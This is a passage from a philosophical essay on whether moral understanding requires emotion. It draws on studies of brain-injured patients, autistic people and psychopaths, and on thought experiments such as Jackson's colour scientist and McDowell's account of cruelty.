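| Not moral | 18 | Steering a harvester towards the larger crop of turnips | Normal |
| Moral, impersonal | 11 | Keeping the cash from a rich man's lost wallet | Normal |
| Personal, low conflict | 8 | Leaving a bleeding hiker by the road to protect the car's leather seats | Normal |
| Personal, high conflict | 13 | Shooting a dying sailor so that the oxygen lasts for the rest of the crew | "Yes" more often than in either comparison group |

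The patients therefore differed from other people on only about a quarter of the stories. They wouldn't abandon the hiker, but they were unusually willing to kill one person with their own hands to save several. Six patients is a very small sample, though at least two later studies of other patients found the same tendency.

Skin conductance measurements are some evidence that the missing emotion explains the difference. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people with a stronger skin response to a dilemma are less likely to endorse the harm, and that patients with this damage endorse it without showing the response.

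The questions were worded "Would you", as Cima's were, so these answers too may be predictions of what the patients would do rather than moral judgments. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because in later research such patients also approved of more sacrifices when somebody else would carry them out. More basically, nobody knows whether the captain should shoot the sailor, who will die whatever happens, and plenty of philosophers would say that he should. The stories therefore can't show that the patients' judgments are worse than other people's, only that they are different.

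### Failed murders and unfair offers

The study by Young and colleagues provides better evidence of a mistake. Its nine patients judged stories like the one about Grace and the white powder. They rated accidents, successful murders and harmless acts much as the comparison groups did, but found failed attempts to harm far more permissible. All nine judged a failed poisoning less harshly than an accidental one, whereas healthy adults usually judge it at least as harshly. Psychopathic prisoners, by contrast, were lenient about accidents but not about failed attempts.

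Young and colleagues had predicted this result. In earlier studies, people with this damage responded emotionally to events that happened to them, such as losing money, but responded weakly to events they had to infer or imagine. The patients had to infer a would-be poisoner's intention, and if the friend was fine, nothing else in the story was upsetting. The researchers didn't record emotional responses during the task, so this explanation relies on the earlier studies. The patients had at least noticed the intention, because they still rated a failed poisoning as worse than serving sugar with no intent to harm.

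Martin supposed that Clara would have no complaint about Tom if no trouble had followed. The patients come close to making the same mistake about attempted murder. They could presumably have said that attempted murder is a crime, and applying that rule would have given them the usual answer. So they seem to have judged each story for themselves, with less to base their judgment on than other people have.

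Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found, however, that patients with ventromedial damage refused low offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people did. In this game, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a second, who can accept the offer or refuse it and leave both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, but Frith and Singer (2008), in *The role of social cognition in decision making*, report that most people refuse less than about a third of the sum. Someone whose emotions were uniformly dull should accept more of these insulting offers than most people do, so it would be wrong to picture the patients as calm calculators.

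The difference between imagined and actual events may explain this too. Nobody really dies in the sacrifice stories, but in the game another player really is offering the patient a bad deal. If the injury mainly weakens feelings about imagined events, a patient could be unmoved by the sailor and still lose his temper over money. "Dulled emotion" would then be too simple a description of the injury, and experiments that use stories would tend to test patients when they are least emotional.

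Hypothetical answers may be a poor guide to conduct. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) discusses an experiment in which participants could divert an electric shock from five mice to one. Of those who only read about the choice, 34 per cent chose not to divert the shock, compared with 16 per cent of those who stood in front of the cages. The second group's choices did not correlate with their answers to surveys about moral dilemmas.

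### Injury before there is anything to remember

Similar damage in infancy is much rarer. In 1999 neurologists described two cases, a woman and a man in their early twenties. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the man when he was three months old. Both had seemed to recover well. But at age three the girl hardly reacted to punishment, and by 14 she needed residential treatment. She stole, lied constantly and was dangerously insensitive to the needs of her own baby. The man ran up debts, stole clumsily and sometimes attacked people. Neither expressed guilt. Both came from stable, educated families, and their brothers and sisters were well adjusted.

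Their intelligence was normal, as it is in people injured later, but when they discussed moral dilemmas they considered mainly how to avoid punishment, which is typical of a ten-year-old. People injured as adults can usually produce the right moral considerations in a laboratory, even if they manage their own lives badly. They seldom steal or hurt anyone, and their poor decisions tend to harm mainly themselves.

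Two patients could be misleading, particularly as one had damage on both sides of the brain and the other only on the right, but a larger study supports the contrast. *Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014) found that people with early damage were more inclined to approve of acts that break a moral rule for selfish reasons. They had been injured at 16 or younger, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, and they answered 50 hypothetical "Would you" questions. People injured as adults reject selfish acts such as leaving the hiker as firmly as anyone else.

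The obvious interpretation is that people need feeling to acquire morality but can manage with less of it afterwards. By 40, a person has often felt pity and shame, and knows that it is wrong to leave an injured man by the road. He can still know this even if seeing the man no longer moves him much. Hume could accept this interpretation, and so could a mild rationalist who thinks that feelings help children notice reasons that don't themselves depend on feeling.

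The neurologists suggested that the early injury had damaged the ability to learn from reward and punishment, so a lack of sympathy may not be what kept these two patients from learning morality. Both did badly at a gambling task with nothing moral in it, because they kept choosing cards that paid well at once but lost more in the long run. A child who cannot learn from being scolded will miss much of what parents teach about morality, however sorry he feels for other children. The cases don't prove that such a child could never learn, and the neurologists thought that a different balance of rewards and punishments, or drugs, might help. Still, the rest of the brain did not easily make up for the early injury. Children who lose the whole left half of the cortex, on which language normally depends, seem to end up with milder problems in language than these two had in their dealings with people.

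### Emotion against deliberation

The best-known explanation of why adult patients approve of the sacrifices is the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. It holds that the thought of pushing a man off a footbridge sets off a quick feeling of alarm, which inclines people to refuse, while slower deliberation about the number of lives at stake inclines them to accept. Pulling a lever sets off little alarm, so most people accept that version. Patients with ventromedial damage do not feel the alarm in either version, so they decide both by deliberation.

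The patients matter a great deal to this theory because an injury comes closer to showing a cause than a brain scan, which can show only that activity in some region accompanies a judgment. Critics replied that the patients were evidence against Greene, who had linked deliberation to an area near the very front of the brain that their injuries seemed to include. If he was right, the critics argued, the patients should have become worse at counting lives. Greene answered that the damage that mattered was near the midline, where it removes the emotion, and that deliberation depends on another area that the patients still had. Quinlan and Cohen regard this as one of several adjustments that defenders of the theory have made after seeing the data. They have a point about the anatomy, but the psychological claim that people who feel less alarm will accept more sacrifices does not depend on where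 in the brain the counting takes place.

The claim about speed has less support. If people accept a sacrifice because they deliberate, they should refuse more often when they answer quickly or while distracted. Quinlan and Cohen cite a study of more than 1,400 people in which neither time pressure nor a distracting task made any difference. In another experiment, people gave their first reaction and then a considered answer, and about 87 per cent of those who finally accepted the sacrifice had accepted it at once. Greene may be right that a feeling holds people back from pushing the man, but wrong that only slow reasoning leads them to accept it.

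Quinlan and Cohen also object more generally that a researcher who treats "yes" as a sign of utilitarian reasoning and "no" as a sign of emotion has to assume that people use no other kind of reasoning, that each kind always favours the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes in applying it. Experiments that sort answers this way cannot test the theory, because they presuppose it. They think the model that Gawronski and Ng use has much of the same problem. The objection undermines the label "utilitarian" for the patients' answers, but it is no reason to dismiss the answers themselves. If the patients had merely been confused or careless, they should also have gone wrong about the turnips and the hiker, and they didn't.

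The philosopher Guy Kahane has argued this point most forcefully. A utilitarian gives everyone's welfare equal weight and wants the total to be as large as possible, but a man who agrees to shoot the sailor may just mind killing less, as Gawronski and Ng suspect psychopaths do. Five professional philosophers examined the stories used with the six patients and found that only 45 per cent of the impersonal ones and 48 per cent of the personal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian option and one based on duty. The hiker story clearly offers no such choice, because no moral theory recommends leaving him there.

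Other research also suggests that weaker concern for the victim is enough to explain the patients' answers. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, which studies people who have trouble identifying their own feelings, attributes those answers to a reduced empathic response that makes harming someone less distressing to contemplate. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* reports that patients with a thinner cortex in and around the right ventromedial region minded harming others less, but it found no such relation for harm to themselves. The second result is only modestly significant, but neither paper gives any reason to think that the injury makes people care more about the five.

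The patients are not simply callous, though, or they would abandon the hiker. Perhaps they remember a rule that settles his case, while no rule settles the sailor's, so most people rely on how shooting him would feel. This does not easily explain the patients' leniency towards failed murders, because a rule covers those too. Patients may remember that rule but need something in the story, such as a bleeding man, to bring it to mind.

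These patients may have lost more than feeling. McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, review evidence that people with ventromedial damage have trouble imagining scenes and recalling how events unfolded. A patient might agree to shoot a sailor because he cannot picture himself doing it. But poor imagination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the 2016 study by McCormick and colleagues of five men with damage to the hippocampus, a deeper brain structure on which vivid memory and imagination depend. These men also struggled to picture the consequences, but they still felt alarm at the thought of killing. They accepted fewer sacrifices than healthy men did, showed more arousal in skin measurements, and said they had gone by emotional instinct.

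Another possibility is that the ventromedial cortex does not produce the alarm. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) suggests that it regulates emotion, and Greene has come to think that it combines feelings with other considerations into an overall verdict. The patients might then have feelings that they cannot use in making decisions. This would fit their behaviour in the ultimatum game, where they show plenty of emotion, and it would make them weaker evidence about a being that has no feelings.

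### Adding emotion instead of removing it

If emotion causes moral judgments, adding emotion should also change them. In 2005 Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, "often" for some and "take" for others. The participants then condemned misdeeds more harshly if the story contained their word. Some even found fault with a student who had only chosen interesting topics for discussion, although they could not explain why. Other psychologists got similar results with a foul smell, a filthy desk and a bitter drink.

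The finding that disgust makes moral judgments harsher has not held up well. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 studies, published and unpublished, and found that disgust made judgments harsher by an average of 0.11 of a standard deviation, too little to notice in everyday life. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate was −0.01, effectively zero. Several of the original researchers replied that the uncorrected figure confirmed their findings, and correcting for unpublished studies does involve some guesswork. Replications that report every result avoid this problem. In one experiment with 57 people, a bitter drink had made judgments harsher, but the effect did not appear when student laboratories repeated the experiment 11 times, with 1,137 people in all.

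Sentimentalists can accept this, as they can accept May's similar point about stray emotions. A foul smell is irrelevant to whether a student chose his topics well, but alarm at the thought of shooting a sailor is a response to the shooting itself, and the patients seem to lack that alarm. Still, the disgust experiments once looked like independent support for the idea that emotion drives moral judgment, and they had far larger samples than any study of brain injury could. Without them, the causal case rests more heavily on a few dozen patients who each have several impairments.

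### Roskies on acquired sociopathy

Neurologists sometimes call these patients' condition "acquired sociopathy". The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that it refutes motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment brings some motivation with it, at least in a rational person. The patients had used moral words competently for decades before the injury, which left their language and reasoning intact. So when they say that it is wrong to leave an injured man by the road, they mean what they always meant. Yet they often fail to act on what they know, and they lack the skin-conductance response that normally accompanies such judgments. Roskies took the missing response as a sign that the motivation was missing too, which would mean that they judge sincerely without being motivated.

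Roskies's examples are better than the psychopath in one respect. A psychopath may only have learned to use "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, but it is much less plausible that a woman of 50 stopped meaning what she said when a surgeon removed a tumour. The patients' judgments of failed murder also support Roskies, since a patient who merely reported other people's opinions would have condemned the poisoner.

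An internalist may also say that the injury has made the patients irrational, and that internalism applies only to rational people. Roskies replied that this doesn't help if being rational just means being moved by one's moral judgments, because internalism would then be true by definition. The internalist therefore needs some other sign that the patients are irrational. The gambling task might provide one, since people with this damage keep choosing the losing cards even when their own winnings are at stake.

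Jeanette Kennett, who had disputed the argument from psychopaths, and Cordelia Fine replied to Roskies that the evidence does not show that the patients lack moral motivation. A patient who sweats less at a picture of a mutilated body may still be inclined to help an injured man, and people injured as adults seldom commit the thefts and assaults one would expect if they had lost moral motivation. They mostly fail at planning and self-control, which damages their own interests more than anyone else's. Kennett and Fine also distinguished judging what someone in a story should do from judging, in the middle of a situation, that one ought to do something now. Internalism is most plausible for the second kind of judgment. The patients are good at the first kind, but because they have trouble applying what they know to real life, they may often fail to make the second. A man who drives past the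 hiker because it never occurs to him that he should stop is not a counterexample to internalism, since he has not judged that he ought to stop.

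## Autistic people: moral concern when other minds are hard to read

People sometimes fail to help because they haven't noticed that anyone needs help, and such a failure doesn't show whether they would have cared. The difference between not noticing and not caring is very important in philosophical writing about autism, a lifelong developmental condition that affects how people communicate and experience the world. Many autistic people find it hard to tell from a face or a tone of voice what a non-autistic person is thinking or feeling. Suppose one of Clara's colleagues is autistic and doesn't realise from her silence that Tom has upset her. Once she explains, he may see at once why the betrayal matters to her, which Martin never saw even though he condemned it immediately.

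### Kennett's argument

Jeanette Kennett's contrast between psychopaths and autistic people comes from *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), where she uses it to defend Kant against Hume. The argument has five steps:

1. Psychopaths are amoral, and the usual explanation is that they lack empathy.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy, according to the clinical literature of the time.
3. Many autistic people are nevertheless conscientious.
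4. A lack of empathy therefore cannot explain why psychopaths are amoral.
5. A better explanation is that autistic people have a concern to act on reasons, which Kennett calls "reverence for reason", and psychopaths do not.

Kennett concludes that moral agency requires reverence for reason, not empathy. By empathy she means imagining oneself in another person's position and coming to share that person's feeling as a result. Psychopaths are often better than autistic people at the imagining, so if that skill made people moral, psychopaths should be the more moral group. Kennett limits her argument to autistic people without an intellectual disability.

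Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, examines two of Kennett's examples. Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist, built a mental library of "videotapes" of how people behaved, which she replayed until she could predict what someone would do in a similar situation. Jim Sinclair, an autistic writer, described meeting a person who was sobbing with grief and couldn't answer questions. Sinclair could tell the person was upset and that something would help, but didn't know what. Eventually Sinclair worked out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett thinks Sinclair treated the distress as a reason to act, and relied on a concern to do the right thing rather than on empathy.

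Bollard replies that Grandin may only have wanted to make other people less baffling. Sinclair may have acted from duty, from a wish to do what people normally do when someone cries, or from a desire to comfort the person. Only the first motive would be reverence for reason. Michael Slote, a sentimentalist philosopher, likewise suspects that the people in Kennett's examples mostly wanted to fit in or to please. That would not explain why some autistic people insist on a rule while everyone around them is bending it. The desire to comfort is a more serious problem for Kennett, because the tears may have moved Sinclair. Kant's philanthropist had lost his sympathy for people but could still see what they needed, whereas Sinclair had trouble seeing what the person needed and may have felt plenty of sympathy.

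### Autistic children and the moral/conventional task

Kennett's claim that autistic people have moral concerns has experimental as well as anecdotal support. In 1996 James Blair, who had tested psychopathic patients the year before, gave the moral/conventional task to a small group of autistic children. The children, including those who failed the standard tests of working out what another person believes, treated hurting someone as a different kind of wrong from breaking a classroom rule.

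A child might pass the task just by condemning whatever makes somebody cry. Alan Leslie, Ron Mallon and Jennifer DiCorcia tested this in 2006 with a story in which a child eats his own biscuit and another child, who wanted it, bursts into tears. The autistic children did not condemn the child who ate the biscuit, although they did condemn children who hurt others. They evidently understood that distress counts against an act only in some circumstances, which they would not have learned from alarm at crying alone.

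The results for adults are less clear. In 2011 Tiziana Zalla and colleagues found that autistic adults distinguished harmful acts from breaches of convention, but rated disgusting acts as no less serious than harmful ones and rarely mentioned the victim's welfare when justifying their verdicts. Hills's list of abilities includes explaining a verdict in one's own words, so this may be a gap in understanding. But some of the adults may have thought it too obvious to mention that hitting hurts, and an interviewer expecting a particular kind of answer could easily mistake the omission for ignorance.

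*Autism and Sociopathy* (Holton, 2009) sets out two possible explanations for the contrast between autistic people and psychopaths. The first is that the two groups understand morality equally well but differ in motivation. The second is that they respond to other people's feelings in the same way, but only autistic people grasp the difference between moral and conventional wrongs. The second explanation is now hard to defend, because the forced-choice results suggest that psychopaths can also draw this distinction, and there is good evidence that the two groups respond to feelings differently.

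### Whether the concern is itself a feeling

Victoria McGeer accepted in 2008 that many autistic people are conscientious, but denied that reason alone makes them so. She thinks their concern with rules comes from a strong desire for order, which is affective even if it isn't sympathy. In *Caring and Empathy*, Driver (2010) summarises McGeer's proposal as the view that moral concern has several sources: compassion for others, concern about one's place in the social order, and concern about one's place in the order of the universe. If this is right, morality depends on feeling, as Hume thought, but not all of it comes from sympathy.

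A love of order is not in itself a moral concern, since a misfiled book can also upset someone who loves order. McGeer therefore needs the other sources to explain why some kinds of disorder, such as cheating, seem wrong rather than merely untidy. Kennett could also reply that Kant himself considered respect for the moral law a feeling. Kant and McGeer disagree about whether reason produces the feeling or merely serves it, and it is hard to see how Grandin's or Sinclair's account of their own actions could settle that.

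In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith present the dispute as a paradox. If empathy is the only source of morality, people without empathy should have no morality. Yet autistic people seem both to lack empathy and to have a sense of morality. Kennett resolves the paradox by denying that empathy is the only source. McGeer agrees, but thinks a follower of Hume can accept this too. Slote answers that autistic people either have empathy or have no genuinely moral motives, depending on the facts.

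Driver argues that sentimentalism needs only the claim that moral agents care, and that caring does not require catching other people's feelings. A doctor deciding which casualties to treat first has to dampen her response to their pain, but she still cares about them. This seems right, and it gives the sentimentalist a better answer than Slote's suspicion about motives. But Driver also assumes that autistic people do not seem to catch others' emotions, which appears to be false for many of them.

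### Sharing distress and noticing it

Bollard describes an experiment in which parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. The autistic children were less likely than the others to notice, but those who did notice responded emotionally and tried to comfort the parent as often as other children did. In another experiment, autistic adults had trouble inferring what people in photographs were feeling, but once the experimenters told them, they reacted about as strongly as non-autistic adults. Grandin behaved similarly with the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She didn't notice that he had arrived tired and thirsty, but when he told her about a young man whose violent tics had led him to gouge out his own eyes, it affected her deeply.

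Some autistic people do share others' feelings less than most people, and the reason may be alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. A person with alexithymia may know they are upset without knowing whether they are angry, sad or disgusted. Emma Kinnaird and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2019 and found high levels of alexithymia in about half of autistic people, compared with about one in twenty non-autistic people. A researcher who compares the two groups without measuring alexithymia can therefore easily mistake its effects for those of autism.

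An experiment published in 2010 separated the effects of autism from those of alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. The researchers recruited 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic adults, with high and low levels of alexithymia in both groups. They measured each participant's brain activity while another person in the room received painful stimulation. Participants knew when the other person was in pain without having to read a face, so difficulty reading expressions could not affect the result. The other person's pain increased activity in the left anterior insula, a region that also responds to one's own pain. In both groups, this response was weaker in people with more alexithymia. Once the researchers allowed for alexithymia, the autistic and non-autistic participants did not differ.

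With only 36 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Activity in the insula is also an indirect sign of shared feeling, because the region responds to many other things. Still, the result fits the behaviour of the children who noticed the toy hammer. Alexithymia also seems to be linked to moral judgment. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* describes a survey of 331 people with no psychiatric diagnosis. Those with more alexithymia were more likely to approve of pushing the man off the footbridge, apparently because they felt less concern for him. The survey did not separate alexithymia from autistic traits, and approving of that sacrifice does not make someone amoral.

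This evidence undermines Kennett's second step. Psychopaths share little of other people's distress, whereas many autistic people share it once they know about it. The groups therefore differ in affective empathy as well as conscientiousness, so comparing them cannot show that empathy plays no part in explaining the moral difference. Bollard thinks affective empathy helps autistic people act from duty by alerting them to what matters in a situation. She cites Kant in support, who says people should seek out sickrooms and debtors' prisons to cultivate their compassion. Kennett's argument would be stronger if it concerned only autistic people with severe alexithymia who share little of others' distress. If they turned out to be as conscientious as anyone else, affective empathy would look much less important.

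### The double empathy problem

Most of this research treats misreading as a difficulty that autistic people have. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that the difficulty is mutual, and called it the "double empathy problem". People who experience the world very differently have trouble understanding each other, but because non-autistic people are the majority, the autistic person gets the blame when a conversation goes wrong. There is evidence that non-autistic people have trouble recognising autistic people's expressions and states of mind, and that they overestimate how self-centred autistic people are.

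If a mismatch causes the trouble, autistic people should communicate well with each other. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues tested this in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*. A researcher read a surreal story about a bear to one person, who told it to a second, and so on through eight people. The 72 adults formed nine chains, of which three were autistic, three were non-autistic and three alternated between the two. Out of 30 details, the average participant passed on 13.0 in the autistic chains, 12.4 in the non-autistic chains and 8.9 in the mixed ones.

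Three chains of each kind are very few, though other researchers have often treated this result as evidence of a breakdown between autistic and non-autistic people. Nobody can pass on a detail that someone earlier in the chain left out, so the eight people in a chain do not provide eight independent results. The mixed chains were also behind from the start. According to Crompton and colleagues' regression, the first person in a mixed chain passed on about five and a half fewer details than the first person in a non-autistic chain. The gap then narrowed, which implies that the mixed chains lost details more slowly, although Crompton and colleagues describe the loss as faster. The first person in a mixed chain was always non-autistic, had heard the story from the researcher, and knew that the next person was autistic. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been anxious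 or have simplified the story on purpose. The mixed chains still did somewhat worse when the researchers measured everyone against the first person in their own chain.

The team repeated the experiment with 311 people and published the results in 2025. Salvesen Mindroom Research Centre (2024) lists it as a Registered Report, meaning that the journal accepted the plan before seeing any results. The larger experiment again found that autistic people share information with each other as well as non-autistic people do, but this time the mixed chains passed on as much of the story as the others. The earlier drop in mixed chains had been the most striking evidence for a mismatch, so University of Edinburgh's *Study sheds light on how autistic people communicate* is only partly right to present the new results as confirmation of the earlier findings.

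The same team found no drop in a visual task either. In *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025) had 310 adults in 54 chains show each other how to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. They had expected mixed chains to do worse, and suggested that the task might have been too visual for differences in conversational style to matter. That explanation looks weaker now that the team has found the same result with a spoken story.

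Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025) reports, however, that mixed pairs in the story experiment got on less well, and that people had better rapport if they knew whether their partner was autistic. Milton's idea still holds for rapport, though none of the chains tested it very directly, because repeating a story about a bear does not require anyone to work out what their partner feels.

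### Judging understanding by likeness

Some philosophers have argued that autistic people's difficulty in reading others limits their moral agency. According to Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), Deborah Barnbaum argued that autistic people lack moral capacity altogether, and Nathan Stout argued more cautiously that they struggle with the finer details of moral judgment. The post, whose author is autistic, argues in reply that if misreading other people limits moral agency, and non-autistic people also misread autistic people, then non-autistic people's agency is limited too.

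Barnbaum could accept this only if she also accepted that almost nobody is a full moral agent. It is more plausible that someone can misread a person and still understand morality. A non-autistic manager who mistakes an autistic employee's flat voice for indifference may hurt her as a result, but his mistake doesn't show that he fails to understand why hurting her would be wrong. Stout's more modest claim is harder to dismiss, because people who often miss what others feel will sometimes misjudge how their actions have affected others. But this is also true of the manager, and telling him what he missed may be enough to correct his mistake.

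If people sympathise more with those like themselves, as Hume thought, an observer who relies on sympathy will tend to underrate the understanding of anyone whose face, voice or explanations are unfamiliar, and may overrate a charming psychopath's. In a mild example from the larger story experiment, the mixed pairs felt less at ease with each other but passed the story on just as well. Clara would learn more about her autistic colleague by telling him she is upset, asking why Tom's act was wrong, and seeing what he makes of Tom's secret bid for her post.

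## A person who knows the reasons and feels nothing

None of the psychopaths, brain-injured patients or autistic people whom psychologists have tested is known to lack moral feeling completely, so philosophers have to imagine such a person to ask whether they could understand morality. Suppose Ingrid has read all of moral philosophy and many novels, histories and court reports. If someone asks her about Tom, she says he did wrong because Clara trusted him and he took advantage of it. She adds that his secret bid for Clara's post would have been a similar betrayal, but that calling a doctor would not have been. She is right about every case anyone puts to her, and she can always explain why. But she has never felt guilt, indignation or concern for anyone.

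Martin had the right verdict on Tom but no explanation for it. Ingrid has the explanation as well, so if she lacks moral understanding, she lacks something she couldn't learn by being told.

### The colour scientist

Ingrid resembles Mary, a scientist the philosopher Frank Jackson invented in 1982. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything science can teach about colour. She knows what wavelengths a ripe tomato reflects, how they affect the eye and brain, and which things people call red. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn for the first time what red looks like.

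Jackson used the story to argue that the physical facts leave something out. Kauppinen (2024), in *How Emotions Grasp Value*, uses it to distinguish knowing a fact from grasping it. While still in her room, Mary can know from her reading that a tomato in the kitchen is red, infer that it is coloured, and rely on other people's judgment about its exact shade. But Kauppinen thinks she only partially grasps the fact that the tomato is red, because she doesn't fully grasp what it is for something to be red.

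Like Mary, Ingrid has facts, inferences and other people's reports, but lacks an experience that more reading would not give her. Mary would get it by leaving her room, but Ingrid has already seen plenty of betrayals and felt nothing, so she is more like a scientist born without colour vision.

Mary can also explain *why* tomatoes are red better than most people who have seen one, but she lacks acquaintance with redness itself. Hills defines moral understanding as a grasp of why acts are right or wrong, so Mary's example suggests that Ingrid could have it without the experience. Kauppinen accepts this distinction between explanation and acquaintance. His claim is mainly about grasping what wrongness is, and that a particular act is wrong, rather than about explaining why.

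The analogy is weakest where it treats feeling as a kind of seeing. Someone who says that a tomato is red can defend the claim by saying that she saw it, but someone who is angry with Tom can't defend her anger by saying that she feels it. She has to say what he did. Kauppinen treated emotions as similar to perceptions in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, but he now rejects that view and gives this difference as one of his reasons. Ingrid can already say what Tom did, so her lack of anger need not mean that she lacks evidence.

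### Reasons at second hand

In 2018 the philosopher Nathan Robert Howard argued that moral understanding is partly a matter of desire or some similar attitude. He started from the difficulty of acquiring it from what other people say. Suppose Martin's mother tells him that he should visit Clara in hospital, and that the reason is her loneliness. He believes his mother and goes. He knows why he should visit, but it seems wrong to say that he goes because Clara is lonely. Howard's argument runs roughly as follows:

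1. If someone does the right thing only because a reliable person told him what it was and why, his act lacks moral worth.
2. He may still know which fact is the reason for doing it.
3. So knowing that a fact is a moral reason does not put a person in a position to act for that reason.
4. What he lacks is the state that philosophers call moral understanding.
5. The best explanation of why knowledge is not enough is that this state includes an attitude such as desire.
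6. So someone who knows the reasons but has no such attitude lacks moral understanding.

Howard supports the third step by pointing to a similar gap in ordinary belief. A student may know from her teacher that certain axioms prove a theorem, but if she can't follow the proof, she believes the theorem because of the teacher, not the axioms. This example makes the gap credible but doesn't help with the fifth step, because the student lacks the ability to follow the proof, and no desire would make up for that. Hills could say that Martin lacks an ability too. To show that the missing state is a desire, Howard relies on an account of reasons inspired by Donald Davidson, who held that a person's reason for acting combines a belief with a desire or something like it. A follower of Kant would reject this, because Kant thought that recognising a moral law could move a person without any prior desire.

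The argument is also weaker against Ingrid than against Martin, because she can work out the reasons in new cases without anyone's help. And she could have the desire without the feeling. If she had a settled aim of sparing people harm and pursued it calmly, she would have the kind of attitude Howard requires, despite never having felt concern for anyone.

### Feeling as a way of grasping value

Kauppinen's main example comes from *Les Misérables*. Jean, newly released after decades of unjust imprisonment, steals an orphan boy's only coin. He knows it is wrong and shrugs it off. Soon afterwards guilt and shame overwhelm him, and he sees the wrongness of the theft more clearly than ever before, although he has learned nothing new about the boy or the coin. Kauppinen thinks that Jean has come to grasp something he already knew. His argument can be set out in five steps:

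1. If what it is to have a quality can be manifest in experience, nobody fully grasps the quality without having such an experience.
2. Values are positive or negative, and they give people reasons to respond in particular ways.
3. So an experience in which a value is manifest must itself feel positive or negative, and must prompt the person to respond.
4. Only emotions and similar feelings, such as attraction and aversion, do both.
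5. So a person who has never had such feelings does not fully grasp any value.

Kauppinen uses "prompt" to mean something weaker than "motivate". Guilt prompts a person to make amends, and to treat what he did as a reason that should settle the matter unless something weighty counts against it. But someone can be angry about slavery in eighteenth-century Haiti without being motivated to do anything, since nothing can be done about it now. Kauppinen therefore requires feeling but not motivation, while Howard's argument requires something like desire but not feeling. If Ingrid were calmly benevolent, she would meet Howard's requirement but not Kauppinen's.

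The third step is open to doubt, because an experience doesn't have to share the features of what it reveals. A chess player can see that she must move her king without feeling anything good or bad about it. Kauppinen considers the similar objection that people might grasp values in an emotionally neutral way. He replies that values are so unlike other facts that we should expect the experience of them to be different too, and that he can't think of any other state that would reveal them. This gives his opponents a reason to describe one, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

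Kauppinen openly assumes the first step. It is plausible for colour, because how red things look is a large part of what most people mean by "red". But how indignation at a betrayal feels seems a much smaller part of what makes the betrayal wrong, since a full account of what was wrong with Tom's act would be mostly about Clara.

Kauppinen also argues that people's grasp of value is limited by what they can feel. He cites a study in which people were willing to give more towards life-saving treatment for one named child than for a group of eight. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* makes a similar argument about the Holocaust. Everyone knows it was atrocious, yet it seems beyond comprehension, and the paper's explanation is that nobody can feel as much as it warrants. If understanding consisted of Hills's abilities, it would be easy to understand how atrocious the Holocaust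 was, since anyone who knows about the camps can explain it.

This captures the familiar experience of knowing about a catastrophe without taking it in. But the donors' feelings led them to value eight children less than one, a mistake that Ingrid wouldn't make. Kauppinen can consistently say that the donors grasped the value of one child's life and merely knew about the others, but this means that a firmer grasp can go with worse judgment.

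Moral principles are another difficulty, because it is hard to see what feeling could correspond to the claim that people should keep their promises. Kauppinen answers that people grasp such principles, as far as they can, through particular cases. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* proposes that a person grasps that lying is wrong if she is disposed to feel anger when others lie to her and guilt when she lies. Her feelings must also fit the exceptions. For example, she might be delighted to discover that her husband's trip to the shop was a cover for a night at the opera.

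### Three cruel acts

Mary could use an instrument that measures light to sort tomatoes from limes without ever seeing a colour. The philosopher John McDowell gave reasons to doubt that anyone could sort acts in a similarly detached way. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), he treated kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and therefore as a kind of knowledge. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), he asked whether an outsider could pick out the acts that a community admires without trying to make sense of its admiration.

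McDowell's example was a community's conception of some virtue, but the word "cruel" illustrates the point equally well. Consider three acts:

- A boy holds a cat's paw against a hot stove.
- A prison guard tells an inmate every Friday, falsely, that his release papers have arrived.
- A dying woman keeps asking whether her son has written, and her daughter, who has his letter in her pocket, says nothing.

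The boy injures an animal, the guard announces good news, and the daughter keeps quiet. An outsider might guess that "cruel" means causing pain, but that would include a vet who sets the cat's broken leg. "Causing distress" would include a doctor who tells a patient the truth about her illness. "Causing distress that does nobody any good" would include a visitor who upsets the dying woman by an innocent slip of the tongue, and it might exclude the guard, whose joke amuses his colleagues. The outsider could add that a cruel person wants the distress, or doesn't mind it, and has no good reason for causing it. This comes close, but he now has to know that telling a patient her diagnosis is a good reason and amusing colleagues isn't. It is hard to see how he could know this without some idea of why people mind cruelty.

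Now suppose a teacher finds a pupil's love poem and reads it to the class, praising every line. She injures nobody, tells no lies and hides nothing. Someone who knows why people object to the other three acts can see at once that this one is cruel too. An outsider with only neutral descriptions to go on has little reason to put it with the others. McDowell's argument, as it applies here, is this:

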